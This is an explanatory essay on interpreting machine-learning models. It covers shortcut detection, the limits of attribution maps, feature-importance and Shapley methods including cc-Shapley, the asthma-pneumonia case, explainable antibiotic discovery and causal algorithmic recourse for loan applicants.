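A model was counted as dependent on a signal if adding the signal moved its output into another class at a rate above 0.85, and as normal if that rate was below 0.1 for all signals and classes. The watermark study lacked this check that adding the signal rarely moves a normal model's output into another class.

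The attribution methods highlighted the tag for dependent models. Their maps were compared with an ideal map that marked only the tag, on a similarity scale where unrelated images score close to 0. For hand X-rays, the maps for dependent models scored between 0.65 and 0.81, but those for normal models still scored between 0.46 and 0.61. For dog breeds, the ranges were 0.71 to 0.88 for dependent models and 0.73 to 0.81 for normal ones, so a highlighted tag was almost no help in telling whether the model depended on it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

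Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Without explanations, the median rating for a model with a shortcut was 4. With maps from SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of a picture, it was 3, even among participants who had been warned about possible shortcuts. The median was 2 only among participants who had received the warning and used TCAV, which tests whether a concept chosen by the user influences the output. Because the user has to choose the concept, TCAV works well for checking a shortcut the user already suspects but can't identify one the user hasn't thought of.

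*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to evaluate explanation methods when the shortcut is unknown. It is less critical of these methods, concluding that some may be effective.

### Faults that attribution did find

Recent successes suggest the milder verdict is right, at least for people who follow up on what they see. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) describes a COVID-19 detector built from chest X-rays from two sources, one with only patients without COVID-19 and the other with patients with and without it. The detector used features from PubMedCLIP, a network pretrained on a large collection of medical images. The detector's overall accuracy, with both classes weighted equally, was 88.6 percent, but it wrongly flagged 40 percent of the patients without COVID-19 in the mixed source. A version of LRP that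 explains why a network treats two images as similar showed that PubMedCLIP matched COVID-19 patients by the text printed on their X-rays. The researchers could have found the high error rate without LRP, but only if they knew which source each X-ray came from.

They also found that CLIP, a general-purpose network, matched pictures of garbage trucks by a logo in the corner. Two other networks relied on the truck in the same pictures, and this difference is again hard to explain by salience alone. When the team put the logo on every truck picture, the accuracy of a classifier based on CLIP fell from 85.0 to 80.5 percent.

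They found a much less visible fault in a detector of manufacturing defects. The detector compared each product photograph with pictures of flawless products, and LRP showed that it relied partly on very fine variations between pixels, including in the background. When the team switched to a better resizing method, which smooths out such variations, the share of defects the detector missed rose from 4 to 26 percent.

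Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, compare a suspect model with two others. One is a sounder reference model, trained on balanced data, and the other is trained to predict a sensitive attribute, such as sex, from the same kind of image. They rank the regions of the image by average importance for each model, then measure how well the rankings of the suspect model and the attribute model agree after removing whatever the reference ranking explains. In their tests on faces, chest X-rays and brain scans, this partial correlation was between 0.76 and 0.97 for models with a strong shortcut, and it fell as they added training examples that contradicted the shortcut.

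The comparison removes much of the effect of salience, because a highlighted region counts only if the reference doesn't explain it. But it requires records of the sensitive attribute and enough balanced data to train the reference. Anyone who has these can also detect the shortcut by measuring accuracy separately for each group, so the rankings are mainly useful for showing where in the image the shortcut is.

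Other methods use the training data or change the input. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) trace a prediction to regions of specific training images, and report finding shortcuts that conventional attribution missed. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) uses attribution to choose which parts of an image to mask, or which internal features to suppress, after the model is trained.

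### Testing the model directly

The usual test set does not help detect shortcuts, because it normally comes from the same source as the training data. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that it often contains the same shortcut, so average accuracy overstates how well the model will do elsewhere. A classifier that relied only on Clark and colleagues' watermark would be right 80 percent of the time on confounded data and 50 percent of the time on balanced data.

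If someone has recorded which pictures have the watermark, they don't need new pictures to test for this. Let W be 1 for a picture with a watermark and 0 otherwise. Giving each test picture the weight

$$\frac{P(Y=y)\,P(W=w)}{P(Y=y,\,W=w)}$$

makes W independent of the class. In the confounded data, dogs with a watermark get a weight of 0.25/0.40, or about 0.63, and dogs without one get 0.25/0.10, or 2.5. The weighted accuracy estimates how the model would do on balanced data, provided all four combinations occur in the test set and pictures within each combination look the same in both settings.

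Achara and colleagues report accuracy on the worst-performing of the four groups. A simple classifier could predict a person's gender from the internal features of a biased hair-colour model with an AUROC of 0.98, and from those of the balanced model with an AUROC of 0.97. Both networks therefore encoded gender, and only the accuracy by group showed which one relied on it.

Bordt and colleagues defend direct tests for another reason. A bank that has to explain its decisions may want them to look fair, and it can choose among many legitimate explanation methods and settings. In one of their examples, changing the reference data for SHAP moves almost all of the importance from one feature to another. An examiner can verify such an explanation only by running the model on inputs she chooses, and if she can do that, she might as well test the model directly for discrimination.

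Direct tests also have weaknesses. To paste in a tag or form groups, the tester must already suspect a particular shortcut. Testing on data from a new hospital doesn't require a suspicion, but a drop in accuracy there doesn't reveal its cause. For example, the networks trained without watermarks also did worse on confounded data, although they could not have learned that shortcut. Attribution can suggest which shortcut to test for, and a direct test can then confirm or reject it, so false alarms mostly just waste time.

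### When the test data share the problem

Sometimes the same score can have opposite meanings, and testing on more data of the same kind doesn't help tell them apart. In the hiring example, the function T + 5A gave older applicants 5 extra points. The score for age was the same whether a time limit had lowered older applicants' test results or supervisors had inflated the ratings of older staff. Clark and colleagues say that including a protected attribute only to remove its influence may be desirable in models that predict reoffending.

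Suppose the firm sets A to 0 for everyone to be safe. If supervisors had inflated the ratings, average predictions are now the same for both age groups, as they should be. If the time limit was the cause, older applicants' predictions are now 5 points too low, and the firm has created the discrimination it wanted to avoid. Checking accuracy against more of the firm's ratings would favour keeping the 5 points in both cases, because inflated ratings make an inflated prediction look accurate. If the time limit was the cause but the firm later abolishes it, the 5 points become an undeserved bonus for older applicants.

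The other case comes from a mid-1990s study of pneumonia, which Caruana, Koch and colleagues (2015) revisited in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. The study aimed to predict which patients were at high risk and should be admitted to hospital, and which could go home with antibiotics. One of the simple rules that a program learned from the records was that asthma lowers the risk of dying (Caruana, 2017). Doctors thought the pattern was probably real. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, they explained that patients with asthma probably notice breathing problems sooner, and that hospitals consider them high-risk and treat them aggressively.

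Invented numbers show the danger. Suppose 10 percent of pneumonia patients without asthma die. With ordinary care, 20 percent of those with asthma would die, but the hospital gives them all intensive care, which reduces this to 5 percent. Then

$$P(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma}) = 0.05, \qquad P(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma},\, do(\text{ordinary care})) = 0.20.$$

A model trained on the hospital's records will correctly learn that patients with asthma die half as often as the others. If the hospital then uses the model to decide who can go home, patients with asthma lose the intensive care that kept them alive, and their risk of death quadruples. The records, the model and its score for asthma would all be the same if asthma medication protected against pneumonia and intensive care made no difference. In that case, sending these patients home would be safe.

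This can happen without a confounder. Under the hospital's policy, asthma lowers the death rate because it leads to better care. Testing the model on other patients from this hospital, or from any hospital with the same policy, would only confirm the pattern. Reweighting the records wouldn't help either, since they include no patients with asthma who received ordinary care.

The most accurate method in the original study was a neural network, but the researchers considered it unsafe for patients and used logistic regression instead. An intelligible model, whose parts people can read directly, has since shown similar patterns for a history of chest pain and of heart disease. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls this model good for health insurers but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. Insurers want to predict what will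 happen to patients under existing care, and for that purpose the association between asthma and survival isn't a shortcut.

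## What can explaining a model teach about the world?

The asthma rule was a dangerous guide for deciding whom to admit to hospital, but it described the records correctly, and asking doctors about it drew attention to how hospitals treat patients with asthma. Scientists who explain models hope for findings like this. They care about the model only because it has learned from data about something else, such as students, proteins or molecules, so an explanation has to be right about those things as well as the model.

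### Starting with the question

Freiesleben and colleagues advise scientists to write down which property of the data distribution they want to know before choosing an explanation method. In their example, where students are graded from 0 to 20, this property is the average mathematics grade Y for a given Portuguese grade P. The researcher could get it by averaging the outputs of an optimal network m.

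A trained network m̂ is never quite optimal, so the next step is to show that a nearly optimal network gives nearly the right answer. For squared error, this takes one line:

$$E[(Y-\hat m(X))^2]-E[(Y-m(X))^2]=E[(\hat m(X)-m(X))^2]\;\ge\;E\Big[\big(E[\hat m(X)\mid P]-E[m(X)\mid P]\big)^2\Big].$$

The left-hand side is how much the network's squared error exceeds the lowest achievable squared error. The right-hand side is the squared error of the researcher's answer, averaged over all students. The right-hand side can't be larger than the left, because the network's errors for students with the same Portuguese grade partly cancel when she averages the outputs. If the network's squared error is 0.25 above the minimum, her answers are typically off by at most half a grade point.

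This guarantee has two weaknesses. Her network had a squared error of 8.9 on new students, compared with 16.0 for a linear regression on the Portuguese grade alone, but nobody knows how much of the 8.9 a better model could remove. The guarantee also holds only on average. If 2 percent of students have a particular Portuguese grade, the answer for that grade could be off by 3.5 points even if the average squared error is 0.25.

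The last step is therefore to estimate the error. Part of it comes from the model, which would have turned out differently with other training data, and part comes from averaging over a limited number of students. Freiesleben and colleagues estimated both by repeating the training and the averaging on resampled data. Mathematics grades depended strongly on Portuguese grades only between about 8 and 17, where the confidence intervals were narrow. Few students fell outside this range, so the intervals there were wide, and most of the uncertainty came from the model. The intervals also rely on the untestable assumption that training produces the optimal model on average across possible training sets.

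The researcher could have averaged the students' actual mathematics grades without the network. According to Freiesleben and colleagues, a model helps when the features are easy to collect but the target is not, for example because it lies in the future.

### Three kinds of relevance

Many scientists ask the vaguer question of which features are important. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) shows how that goes wrong. In its example, a data scientist trains a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict daily bicycle rentals from the weather and the calendar. The model explains 90 percent of the variance on new days. She ranks the features with two standard methods, and the rankings disagree.

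The methods answer different questions. A doctor who has measured several biomarkers may want to know which of them are associated with a disease at all, whether a marker adds information once she knows the others, or whether changing the marker would change the disease. Ewald and colleagues emphasise that no importance score can reveal more than one type of association, and that association alone is not enough to establish a causal effect.

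| Relevance of X_j | Definition | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Association alone | Y depends on X_j | Train a model on X_j only and compare it with a constant prediction (LOCI), or test independence directly |
| Association given other features X_G | Y depends on X_j among cases with the same X_G | Train models on X_G with and without X_j; if X_G is all the other features, this is LOCO |
| Causal effect | P(Y \| do(X_j = x)) depends on x | Run a randomised experiment, or use the causal graph and the adjustment formula |

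LOCI and LOCO stand for "leave one covariate in" and "leave one covariate out". Conditional permutation is another way to measure association given all the other features. It replaces a feature's values with random draws from its distribution given the other features, so unlike ordinary shuffling, it doesn't create impossible combinations.

Ewald and colleagues tried the methods on invented data for which they knew the truth. X₁, X₃ and X₅ are independent and have variance 1. X₂ is an almost exact copy of X₁, and X₄ is X₃ plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The target is

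$$Y = X_4 + X_5 + X_4X_5 + \text{noise}.$$

The first two columns of numbers below come from these equations. They show how much adding a feature to an empty set, or removing it from the full set, changes the lowest achievable squared error.

| Feature | Alone (LOCI) | Given all others (LOCO) | Effect on average Y of raising it by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁, X₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X₃ | 1.00 | 0 | 1 |
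| X₄ | 1.01 | 0.02 | 1 |
| X₅ | 1.00 | 2.01 | 1 |

X₃, X₄ and X₅ are almost equally informative by themselves and have the same average effect, but X₅'s LOCO score is a hundred times X₄'s (2.01 against 0.02), because X₃ can nearly replace X₄. Ewald and colleagues even state that only X₅ is associated with the target given the other features. X₄ is too, but its score is too small by comparison to notice. Someone who used LOCO to look for causes would overlook X₄, which acts on Y directly, and X₃, which acts through X₄.

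Permutation importance fits a row of the first table only if the features satisfy strict independence conditions. *xplainfi* (2026), which describes a software package for such methods, likewise warns that importance scores based on prediction error measure how much a prediction relies on a feature under a particular way of removing it, and are not general measures of dependence.

A feature can also score zero and still affect Y. With squared error, the optimal model predicts the average Y for given feature values, so it doesn't use a feature that changes only how widely Y varies. A drug that helps half of all patients and harms the other half equally could therefore look irrelevant. Scores also need to come from data the model hasn't trained on, because pure noise can look important on the training data. And if a scientist tests 1,000 genes unrelated to the outcome at the usual 5 percent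 threshold, about 50 will appear significant unless she corrects for the number of tests.

Explaining a supervised model can reveal a causal effect only with outside knowledge. A partial dependence plot sets one feature to a chosen value and averages the model's output over everyone's other features. For an optimal model, this is exactly the adjustment formula, provided the other features include all common causes of the plotted feature and the target, and nothing that the plotted feature affects. The plotted feature must also not be an effect of the target. In the breakfast example, glucose is an effect of diabetes, so the formula fails. Setting glucose to 125 in the model's input gives an average output of 0.22, but setting everyone's real glucose to 125 would leave the share of diabetics at 0.15.

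### Equally accurate models that disagree

In Ewald and colleagues' example, a linear model with interaction terms explained 99.7 percent of the variance and a random forest 99.4 percent. Permutation importance gave X₁ and X₂ positive scores in the linear model, although neither is related to Y. Training had left the term 0.36x₁ − 0.36x₂ in the formula. This term is practically zero as long as X₂ is a copy of X₁, so it barely affects the error on the original data. When X₁ is shuffled, the two parts no longer cancel, and this term alone adds 2 × 0.36², or about 0.26, to a squared error that was 0.01.

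Many different models can fit the same data equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. A ranking of features by importance usually describes just one of these models. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) compared the ranking from the single best decision tree with the ranking from at least 10,000 nearly optimal trees. It measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Agreement was 0.71 for a diabetes data set but −0.22 for a banking one. Using the best 100 trees instead of one raised these figures to 0.89 and 0.64.

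*Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) measured how much similarly accurate models for understanding street scenes agreed with each other. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement), one type of model averaged 0.32 and another 0.07. In genetics, *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) treats it as established that equally accurate models of gene activity point to different genes, and argues that the range of settings an analyst tries affects which genes get reported.

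Some of this disagreement goes away when the question is about the data. Suppose tests A and B both measure a hormone level Y with variance 1, and each adds an independent error with variance 0.01. A model that uses only A and a model that uses only B both explain 99.0 percent of the variance in Y. Permutation importance is 1.98 for A and 0 for B in the first model, and the reverse in the second. But the average output among people with a given result on test A rises by 0.99 per unit in the first model and by 0.98 in the second. The inequality for the grades example guarantees that two models close to the optimum will have similar averages of this kind.

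The remaining disagreement between models reflects real uncertainty. With few patients and thousands of genes, there may be too little data to tell which of many models is closest to the optimum, and these models can differ even on well-posed questions. Researchers can report the range or distribution of a feature's importance over all nearly optimal models, as *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) describes, or keep only the comparisons that hold across all of them. The paper also considers the harder case in which a relevant variable was never measured. Agreement among models doesn't help then, because they all lack that variable.

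### Features that matter only together

Testing each feature separately would avoid disagreements between large models, and it would keep suppressors off the list. It would also miss some real discoveries. Let X₁ and X₂ be independent, each −1 or 1 with equal probability, and let

$$Y = X_1X_2, \qquad E[Y \mid X_1 = x] = x\,E[X_2] = 0.$$

This is the exclusive-or function, or XOR, whose output depends on whether its two inputs differ. Someone who knows only X₁ or only X₂ can do no better than guess Y, but knowing both is enough to predict Y perfectly. If X₁ and X₂ were variants of two genes and Y a disease, a study that tested one gene at a time would link neither to the disease, however many patients it included.

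Such perfect balance must be rare. If X₂ is 1 in 60 percent of people rather than half, X₁ alone predicts Y correctly 60 percent of the time. But an association this weak is easy to miss in a small study with many genes, even though X₁ and X₂ together would still predict Y perfectly.

Shapley values find the pair because they compare predictions in the context of other features. For a case with X₁ = X₂ = 1, the best prediction of Y is 0 given neither feature or only one, and 1 given both, so each feature gets a score of 0.5. Some discoveries therefore require context, but context also makes suppressors look important.

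### How breakfast comes to look protective

Martin and Haufe show this with the breakfast example. Carbohydrate intake C and diabetes Y are independent. But among patients with a glucose reading G of 125, the probability of diabetes falls from about 96 percent after 20 grams of carbohydrate to 3 percent after 60 grams and less than 0.01 percent after 100 grams.

Their Shapley values measure how well features predict the target itself, rather than explaining a particular model's output. The building block is the change in the best prediction when someone who already knows the features in S also learns X_j:

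$$I_S(X_j) = E[Y \mid X_j, S] - E[Y \mid S].$$

With two features, the score of C is half of its contribution alone plus half of its contribution when G is known:

$$\phi(C) = \tfrac12\big[P(Y{=}1 \mid C) - P(Y{=}1)\big] + \tfrac12\big[P(Y{=}1 \mid C,G) - P(Y{=}1 \mid G)\big].$$

The first bracket is zero. For a reading of 125, P(Y=1 | G) is 0.073. The second bracket is then 0.96 − 0.07 after a small breakfast, which gives a score of 0.44, and 0 − 0.07 after a breakfast of 100 grams, which gives a score of −0.04.

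SHAP software usually plots such scores for many patients at once, with one dot per patient, coloured by the feature's value. Here the dots for large breakfasts lie on the negative side and those for small breakfasts mostly on the positive side. A treatment that really lowered the risk of diabetes would produce the same kind of picture, so the plot doesn't show that breakfast only helps to interpret the glucose reading.

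### Intervening on the context

Martin and Haufe's remedy, causal context Shapley or cc-Shapley, treats the feature in question differently from the features that provide its context. It still uses the observed value of X_j but sets the context features by intervention:

$$I_{do(S)}(X_j) = E[Y \mid X_j, do(S)] - E[Y \mid do(S)].$$

The cc-Shapley value averages these differences over all contexts S, using the same fractions as the ordinary Shapley value.

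For carbohydrate intake in the context of glucose, this means imagining that a drip sets everyone's glucose to 125. Glucose then no longer depends on breakfast or diabetes, so knowing its value creates no association between the two. The probability of diabetes is 0.15 after any breakfast, so the score for breakfast is zero. In general, intervening on a variable deletes the arrows into it, so it doesn't link the variable's causes the way conditioning on a collider can.

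For glucose in the context of breakfast, nothing changes. No arrow leads into C, so setting breakfast to 20 grams has the same consequences as observing that a patient ate 20 grams. The score for glucose still benefits from the information about breakfast. For a glucose reading of 125, the scores are:

| Carbohydrate intake | Probability of diabetes | Shapley, C | Shapley, G | cc-Shapley, C | cc-Shapley, G |
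|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 g | 0.96 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 60 g | 0.03 | −0.02 | −0.10 | 0 | −0.10 |
| 100 g | 0.00 | −0.04 | −0.11 | 0 | −0.11 |

The method also finds the XOR pair. If X₁ and X₂ are causes of Y, intervening on one is the same as observing it, so each feature again gets 0.5. Martin and Haufe say that cc-Shapley satisfies the SAP if the graph is faithful, meaning that variables are independent only when the graph implies it. In the XOR example, X₁ and X₂ each have an arrow to Y but are individually independent of it, so the graph isn't faithful and the SAP fails. This failure is useful here because strictly applying the SAP would have hidden the pair.

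### Why not intervene on everything?

An older method, do-Shapley, which Jung and colleagues proposed in 2022, intervenes on X_j as well:

$$\phi_{do}(X_j) = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{X_j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(E[Y \mid do(X_j,S)] - E[Y \mid do(S)]\big).$$

(Martin and Haufe print the last term as an intervention on X_j, which doesn't match their own general formula for Shapley values.) In the breakfast example, do-Shapley gives both features a score of zero, because neither breakfast nor glucose causes diabetes. That is the right answer for someone looking to prevent diabetes, but it doesn't help someone looking for signs of the disease, because symptoms and test results are effects of a disease and would all get zero.

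The difference matters for confounded features too. Suppose smoking causes both yellow fingers and lung cancer, and both smoking and finger colour are features. Yellow fingers get a do-Shapley value of zero. Their cc-Shapley value is half of their contribution alone, because it averages the case with no context, where the association remains, and the case with an intervention on smoking, which removes it. So cc-Shapley removes collider bias but not all confounding, and a high score does not show that changing the feature would change the outcome.

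Asymmetric Shapley values also give breakfast a score of zero when applied to the target. But Martin and Haufe show that this method treats causal chains inconsistently. If X influences Y through M, X gets credit for everything it reveals about Y. If Y influences X through M, the required order puts M before X, and X gets no credit. In both cases, cc-Shapley gives X half of the contribution it makes by itself.

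A cc-Shapley value is harder to interpret. It measures how informative a feature is about the target, averaged over situations in which someone has intervened to set some of the other features. This is not a causal effect, since glucose gets a high score without causing diabetes. It is also not the feature's value for prediction, since a doctor who didn't know what the patient had eaten would make worse predictions. The score is a reasonable way to screen for interesting variables, but few scientists would have asked for this quantity.

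### How well cc-Shapley has done in tests

Martin and Haufe first generated 3,000 random linear SCMs with eight features and a target. For each, they compared the regression coefficient of X₁ in three cases: X₁ alone, with the observed value of X₂ as context, and with an intervention on X₂ as context. An algorithm inferred the causal graph from the simulated data, which is possible for linear models with the kind of noise they used. When X₂ linked X₁ to the target almost entirely as a collider, observing X₂ usually moved the coefficient of X₁ far from its value alone, while intervening on X₂ left it unchanged. They show this in a scatter plot and give no summary statistic.

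In a second test, the patient has fasted, and the features are glucose, average blood sugar and body mass index (BMI). In the invented equations, a higher BMI raises the risk of diabetes, from 12 percent at a BMI of 25 to 27 percent at 35. Ordinary Shapley values nevertheless made a high BMI look protective. BMI also raises both sugar readings directly, so a high reading is weaker evidence of diabetes when BMI is high. For example, an average blood sugar of 19 in the invented units fits a diabetic with a BMI of 20 or a non-diabetic with a BMI of about 37. With cc-Shapley, intervening on the sugar readings changes nothing, because neither influences BMI or diabetes. The score for BMI is therefore exactly the contribution of BMI alone, which rises with BMI.

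The third test used protein measurements from human cells that Sachs and colleagues published in 2005, and a causal graph of how eight of the proteins influence each other. The task was to predict the level of one of them, PKA. Another protein, PKC, is slightly positively associated with PKA. Its cc-Shapley values were also slightly positive, but its ordinary Shapley values were mixed or negative. For a third protein, Jnk, all the methods gave similar results.

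The first two tests confirm that the method does what the theory predicts. The protein test is weaker evidence. Martin and Haufe fitted an SCM to the measurements and calculated the scores on data simulated from it, so any error in the graph would affect the scores without being visible in them. They also had no independent knowledge of how relevant PKC is.

In all three tests, moreover, success meant that a score agreed with the feature's association alone, which a scientist could have calculated with much less effort and without a causal graph. The reason to use context is to find interactions like XOR, and none of these tests checked whether cc-Shapley finds unknown interactions in realistic data. They did show a smaller benefit. Knowing a patient's breakfast or BMI makes the glucose reading more informative, and cc-Shapley credits this to glucose.

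### What it costs

When neither of the simple cases in the breakfast example applies, Martin and Haufe calculate cc-Shapley by simulation. They fit an equation for each variable as a function of its direct causes, then replace the equations for the context features with random draws that don't depend on those causes. They then train ordinary models on the simulated records to estimate E[Y | X_j, do(S)] and E[Y | do(S)].

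Training these two models for every feature and every context takes 2,048 runs with eight features and about 21 million with 20, although one could reuse some of the models. Approximations exist for other kinds of Shapley values, but Martin and Haufe did not test any for theirs. The method also assumes that the causal graph is known or can be learned from data, and that the noise terms are independent. It needs variables with a fixed meaning, which rules out the pixels of ordinary photographs, where the same pixel may show an ear in one picture and grass in another.

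Users of cc-Shapley values also lose the ability to divide a prediction completely among the features. For the patient who ate 20 grams, the ordinary scores add up to 0.81, the full difference between 0.96 and the population's 0.15, while the cc-Shapley values add up to only 0.36.

### A class of antibiotics

One impressive discovery that involved explaining a model used a simpler method. In *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning*, Wong, Zheng and colleagues (2024) measured how well 39,312 compounds stopped the growth of the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* and how toxic they were to human cells. They trained neural networks on the results, then used the networks to predict both properties for about 12 million other compounds.

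To explain the predictions, a search algorithm then took each compound with high predicted activity and low predicted toxicity and looked for a part of the molecule that the network would still rate as active without the rest. Compounds that share such a part form a possible class of antibiotics. This was useful because chemists can't tell from a list of high-scoring molecules which part to keep when they try to improve one.

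Everything else came from the laboratory. The team tested 283 compounds and found that those active against the bacterium were concentrated in the classes the explanations had suggested. One class worked against strains resistant to the antibiotics methicillin and vancomycin and reduced infections in mice. Neither the network nor the explanation could have established any of this. The compounds are still only drug candidates. Abduljalil, Ataide and Kwan (2026) note in *Antibacterial Drug Discovery* that in traditional drug development about 90 percent of candidate molecules fail before or during the first phase of clinical trials.

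The problem was also favourable because a molecule's structure influences whether bacteria grow in a dish, and the bacteria can't influence the structure. The features are therefore causes of the target rather than effects of it, like a glucose reading. Associations can still mislead. Chemists often make many variants of the same molecule, so an inactive part may appear in most of the active compounds only because it came with the active part. But a chemist can check this by making the molecule without that part and testing it.

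### Is a hypothesis enough?

Many scientists would take this case as a reason not to worry about suppressors and colliders. If an explanation only has to suggest what to test, a wrong suggestion wastes one experiment, and that experiment will show the error. These scientists would not count a theorem about explanations against a method that leads to a new class of antibiotics.

This is a good defence where experiments are cheap and decisive, but the explanation then has to find more than a simpler way of choosing experiments would. Suppose a laboratory can test 20 of 1,000 genes, and ten of the 1,000 matter. Testing 20 genes at random would find at least one of the ten about once in five attempts. An explanation that leads to three of them is valuable, even if the other 17 are false leads. But if ranking the genes by their association with the disease would have led to five, using the explanation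 instead has made the search worse. A plausible picture of important features doesn't show how the success rate compares with that of a simpler method, but the concentration of active compounds in Wong and colleagues' classes is evidence of roughly this kind.

Experiments also can't correct an omission. If a model uses one of two nearly identical genes and its explanation leaves out the other, nobody will test the omitted gene or notice that it is missing. The direction of a score matters too, because a laboratory that trusted the Shapley values for BMI would look for a way that excess weight protects against diabetes.

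In some fields the experiment may never happen. Researchers can't randomly assign people a body mass index for twenty years, or give them asthma to see how they recover from pneumonia. Journals in these fields publish associations from records, and doctors may act on them before anyone tests them in a laboratory. In these fields, a scientist who reports that a feature is important should say which of the three kinds of relevance she means. If she means a causal effect, she needs to defend a causal graph.

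## Which change to the inputs would change the real outcome?

An applicant who was refused a loan also needs to know about causal effects, but for one person rather than a population. When she asks what she would have to change, she may mean which different entries on her form would have led to approval, what she could do to get her next application approved, or what would make her able to repay the loan. Researchers use the word "counterfactual" for all three questions, but the answers can be very different.

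### The nearest input with a different output

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed explanations that answer the question about the form. A typical one states that an applicant with an income of 30,000 pounds would have received the loan with an income of 45,000. To find such a statement for a model f and a case x, they look for the input x′ that solves

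$$\min_{x'}\,\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\big(f(x')-y'\big)^2 + d(x,x'),$$

where y′ is the desired output and d measures distance. In practice, they solve for x′ repeatedly with larger and larger values of λ, which makes a wrong output more and more costly, until the output is close enough to y′. Their distance is

$$d(x,x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}.$$

MAD stands for median absolute deviation, the typical distance of a feature's values from their median. Dividing each feature's change by its MAD makes changes in different units comparable. Adding up absolute changes rather than squared ones favours explanations that change only a few features.

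The choice of distance strongly affects the answer. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. They looked for the smallest changes to the inputs that would bring the predictions for five students to the average. With ordinary squared distance, and race restricted to its two recorded values, the answers included grade averages of 8.4 and −1.6, on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 4. With the distance above, the grade averages stayed the same and the exam scores changed instead.

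Finding the nearest input can also be computationally hard. In *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026) report that this is the case for ensembles and for most single models, with decision trees among the exceptions. The usual methods find some input with the desired output but can't guarantee that no nearer one exists.

Counterfactual explanations don't use a causal model, as Wachter and colleagues acknowledge. In *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Chou, Moreira and colleagues (2021) reviewed algorithms that generate counterfactuals for any type of model and concluded that these algorithms had no basis in causal theory. According to Artelt and colleagues, the plain definition of a counterfactual explanation is still widely used.

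### What a raise does to savings

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, use a loan to show why the nearest input can be bad advice. In their example, the bank approves an application if

$$\text{salary} + 5 \times \text{savings} \;\ge\; 225{,}000.$$

The applicant earns 75,000 dollars a year and has savings of 25,000, so her score is 200,000, which is 25,000 too low. We can make up the difference by adding 25,000 to the number in the salary field alone or 5,000 to the savings alone.

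But people in this example save part of what they earn:

$$\text{savings} = 0.3 \times \text{salary} + U,$$

where U is a personal term that differs from one applicant to the next. A real raise therefore increases savings too. We can calculate the effect of a raise of 10,000 in the same three steps as for the breakfast patient, which have names in the literature:

- Abduction infers the personal term from what we know about the applicant. Here U = 25,000 − 0.3 × 75,000 = 2,500.
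- Action replaces the equation for salary with the new value, 85,000.
- Prediction recomputes the other variables with the same personal term, which gives savings of 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500 = 28,000.

The new score is 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000, so the bank approves the loan. Each extra dollar of salary adds 1 + 5 × 0.3 = 2.5 to the score, which is why 10,000 is enough to close a gap of 25,000. (The equation leaves out time. The extra 3,000 in savings is 30 percent of a year's raise, so the applicant would have to wait a while before reapplying.)

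An applicant who took the explanation literally and held out for a salary of 100,000 would score 262,500, far more than she needs. But if the better-paid job is in an expensive city and her savings fall by 30 cents for every extra dollar of salary, each extra dollar lowers her score by 0.5, and no raise will get her the loan. Karimi and colleagues give the example of a rice farm that moves to higher ground, following a plain counterfactual explanation. Temperature falls by about one degree per 100 metres, which may cancel the benefit.

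A plain counterfactual is safe as advice about the decision if the features it changes don't influence any others. In the loan example, adding 5,000 to savings leaves the salary alone, so the applicant ends up exactly where the explanation put her. In general, Karimi and colleagues recommend searching over actions instead of inputs:

$$\min_{A}\;\mathrm{cost}(A;x) \quad\text{subject to}\quad h(x^{A}) \neq h(x).$$

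Here h is the bank's decision rule, A is a set of feasible interventions in the world, and x^A is the applicant's features after the effects of A have spread. If acting on the nearest counterfactual is feasible, the search considers that action too, so the minimum-cost action never has a higher cost. When cost is measured relative to each feature's range, the raise of 10,000 has about half the cost of the extra 5,000 in savings.

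### Choosing among actions

The result also depends on whether an action adds to a variable or fixes its value. Suppose the applicant gets a raise of 5,000 and borrows 2,500 from her family. If she keeps saving as before and adds the borrowed money, her savings rise to 0.3 × 80,000 + 2,500 + 2,500 = 29,000, and her score is exactly 225,000. The standard do-operation would fix her savings at 27,500 and cut their link to her salary, so her score would be only 217,500. Karimi and colleagues therefore also allow interventions that add to a variable without replacing its equation.

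They also distinguish variables that people can change directly, such as a bank balance, from those that an action can affect only indirectly, such as a credit score. Race can't change at all, so the search must rule out any action that would imply a different race.

Karimi and colleagues tested the causal method on German credit records with four features: gender, age, amount of credit and repayment period. The model classed one 32-year-old man as risky when he asked to borrow 1,938 over 24 months. The nearest counterfactual changed his age to 38, so he would have to wait six years. The causal method recommended reapplying a year later for 800 less, and predicted that his repayment period would fall to 22 months as a result. Among 50 people with unfavourable predictions, acting on plain counterfactuals took on average 39 percent more effort than following the causal recommendation for a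 logistic regression and 65 percent more for a decision tree.

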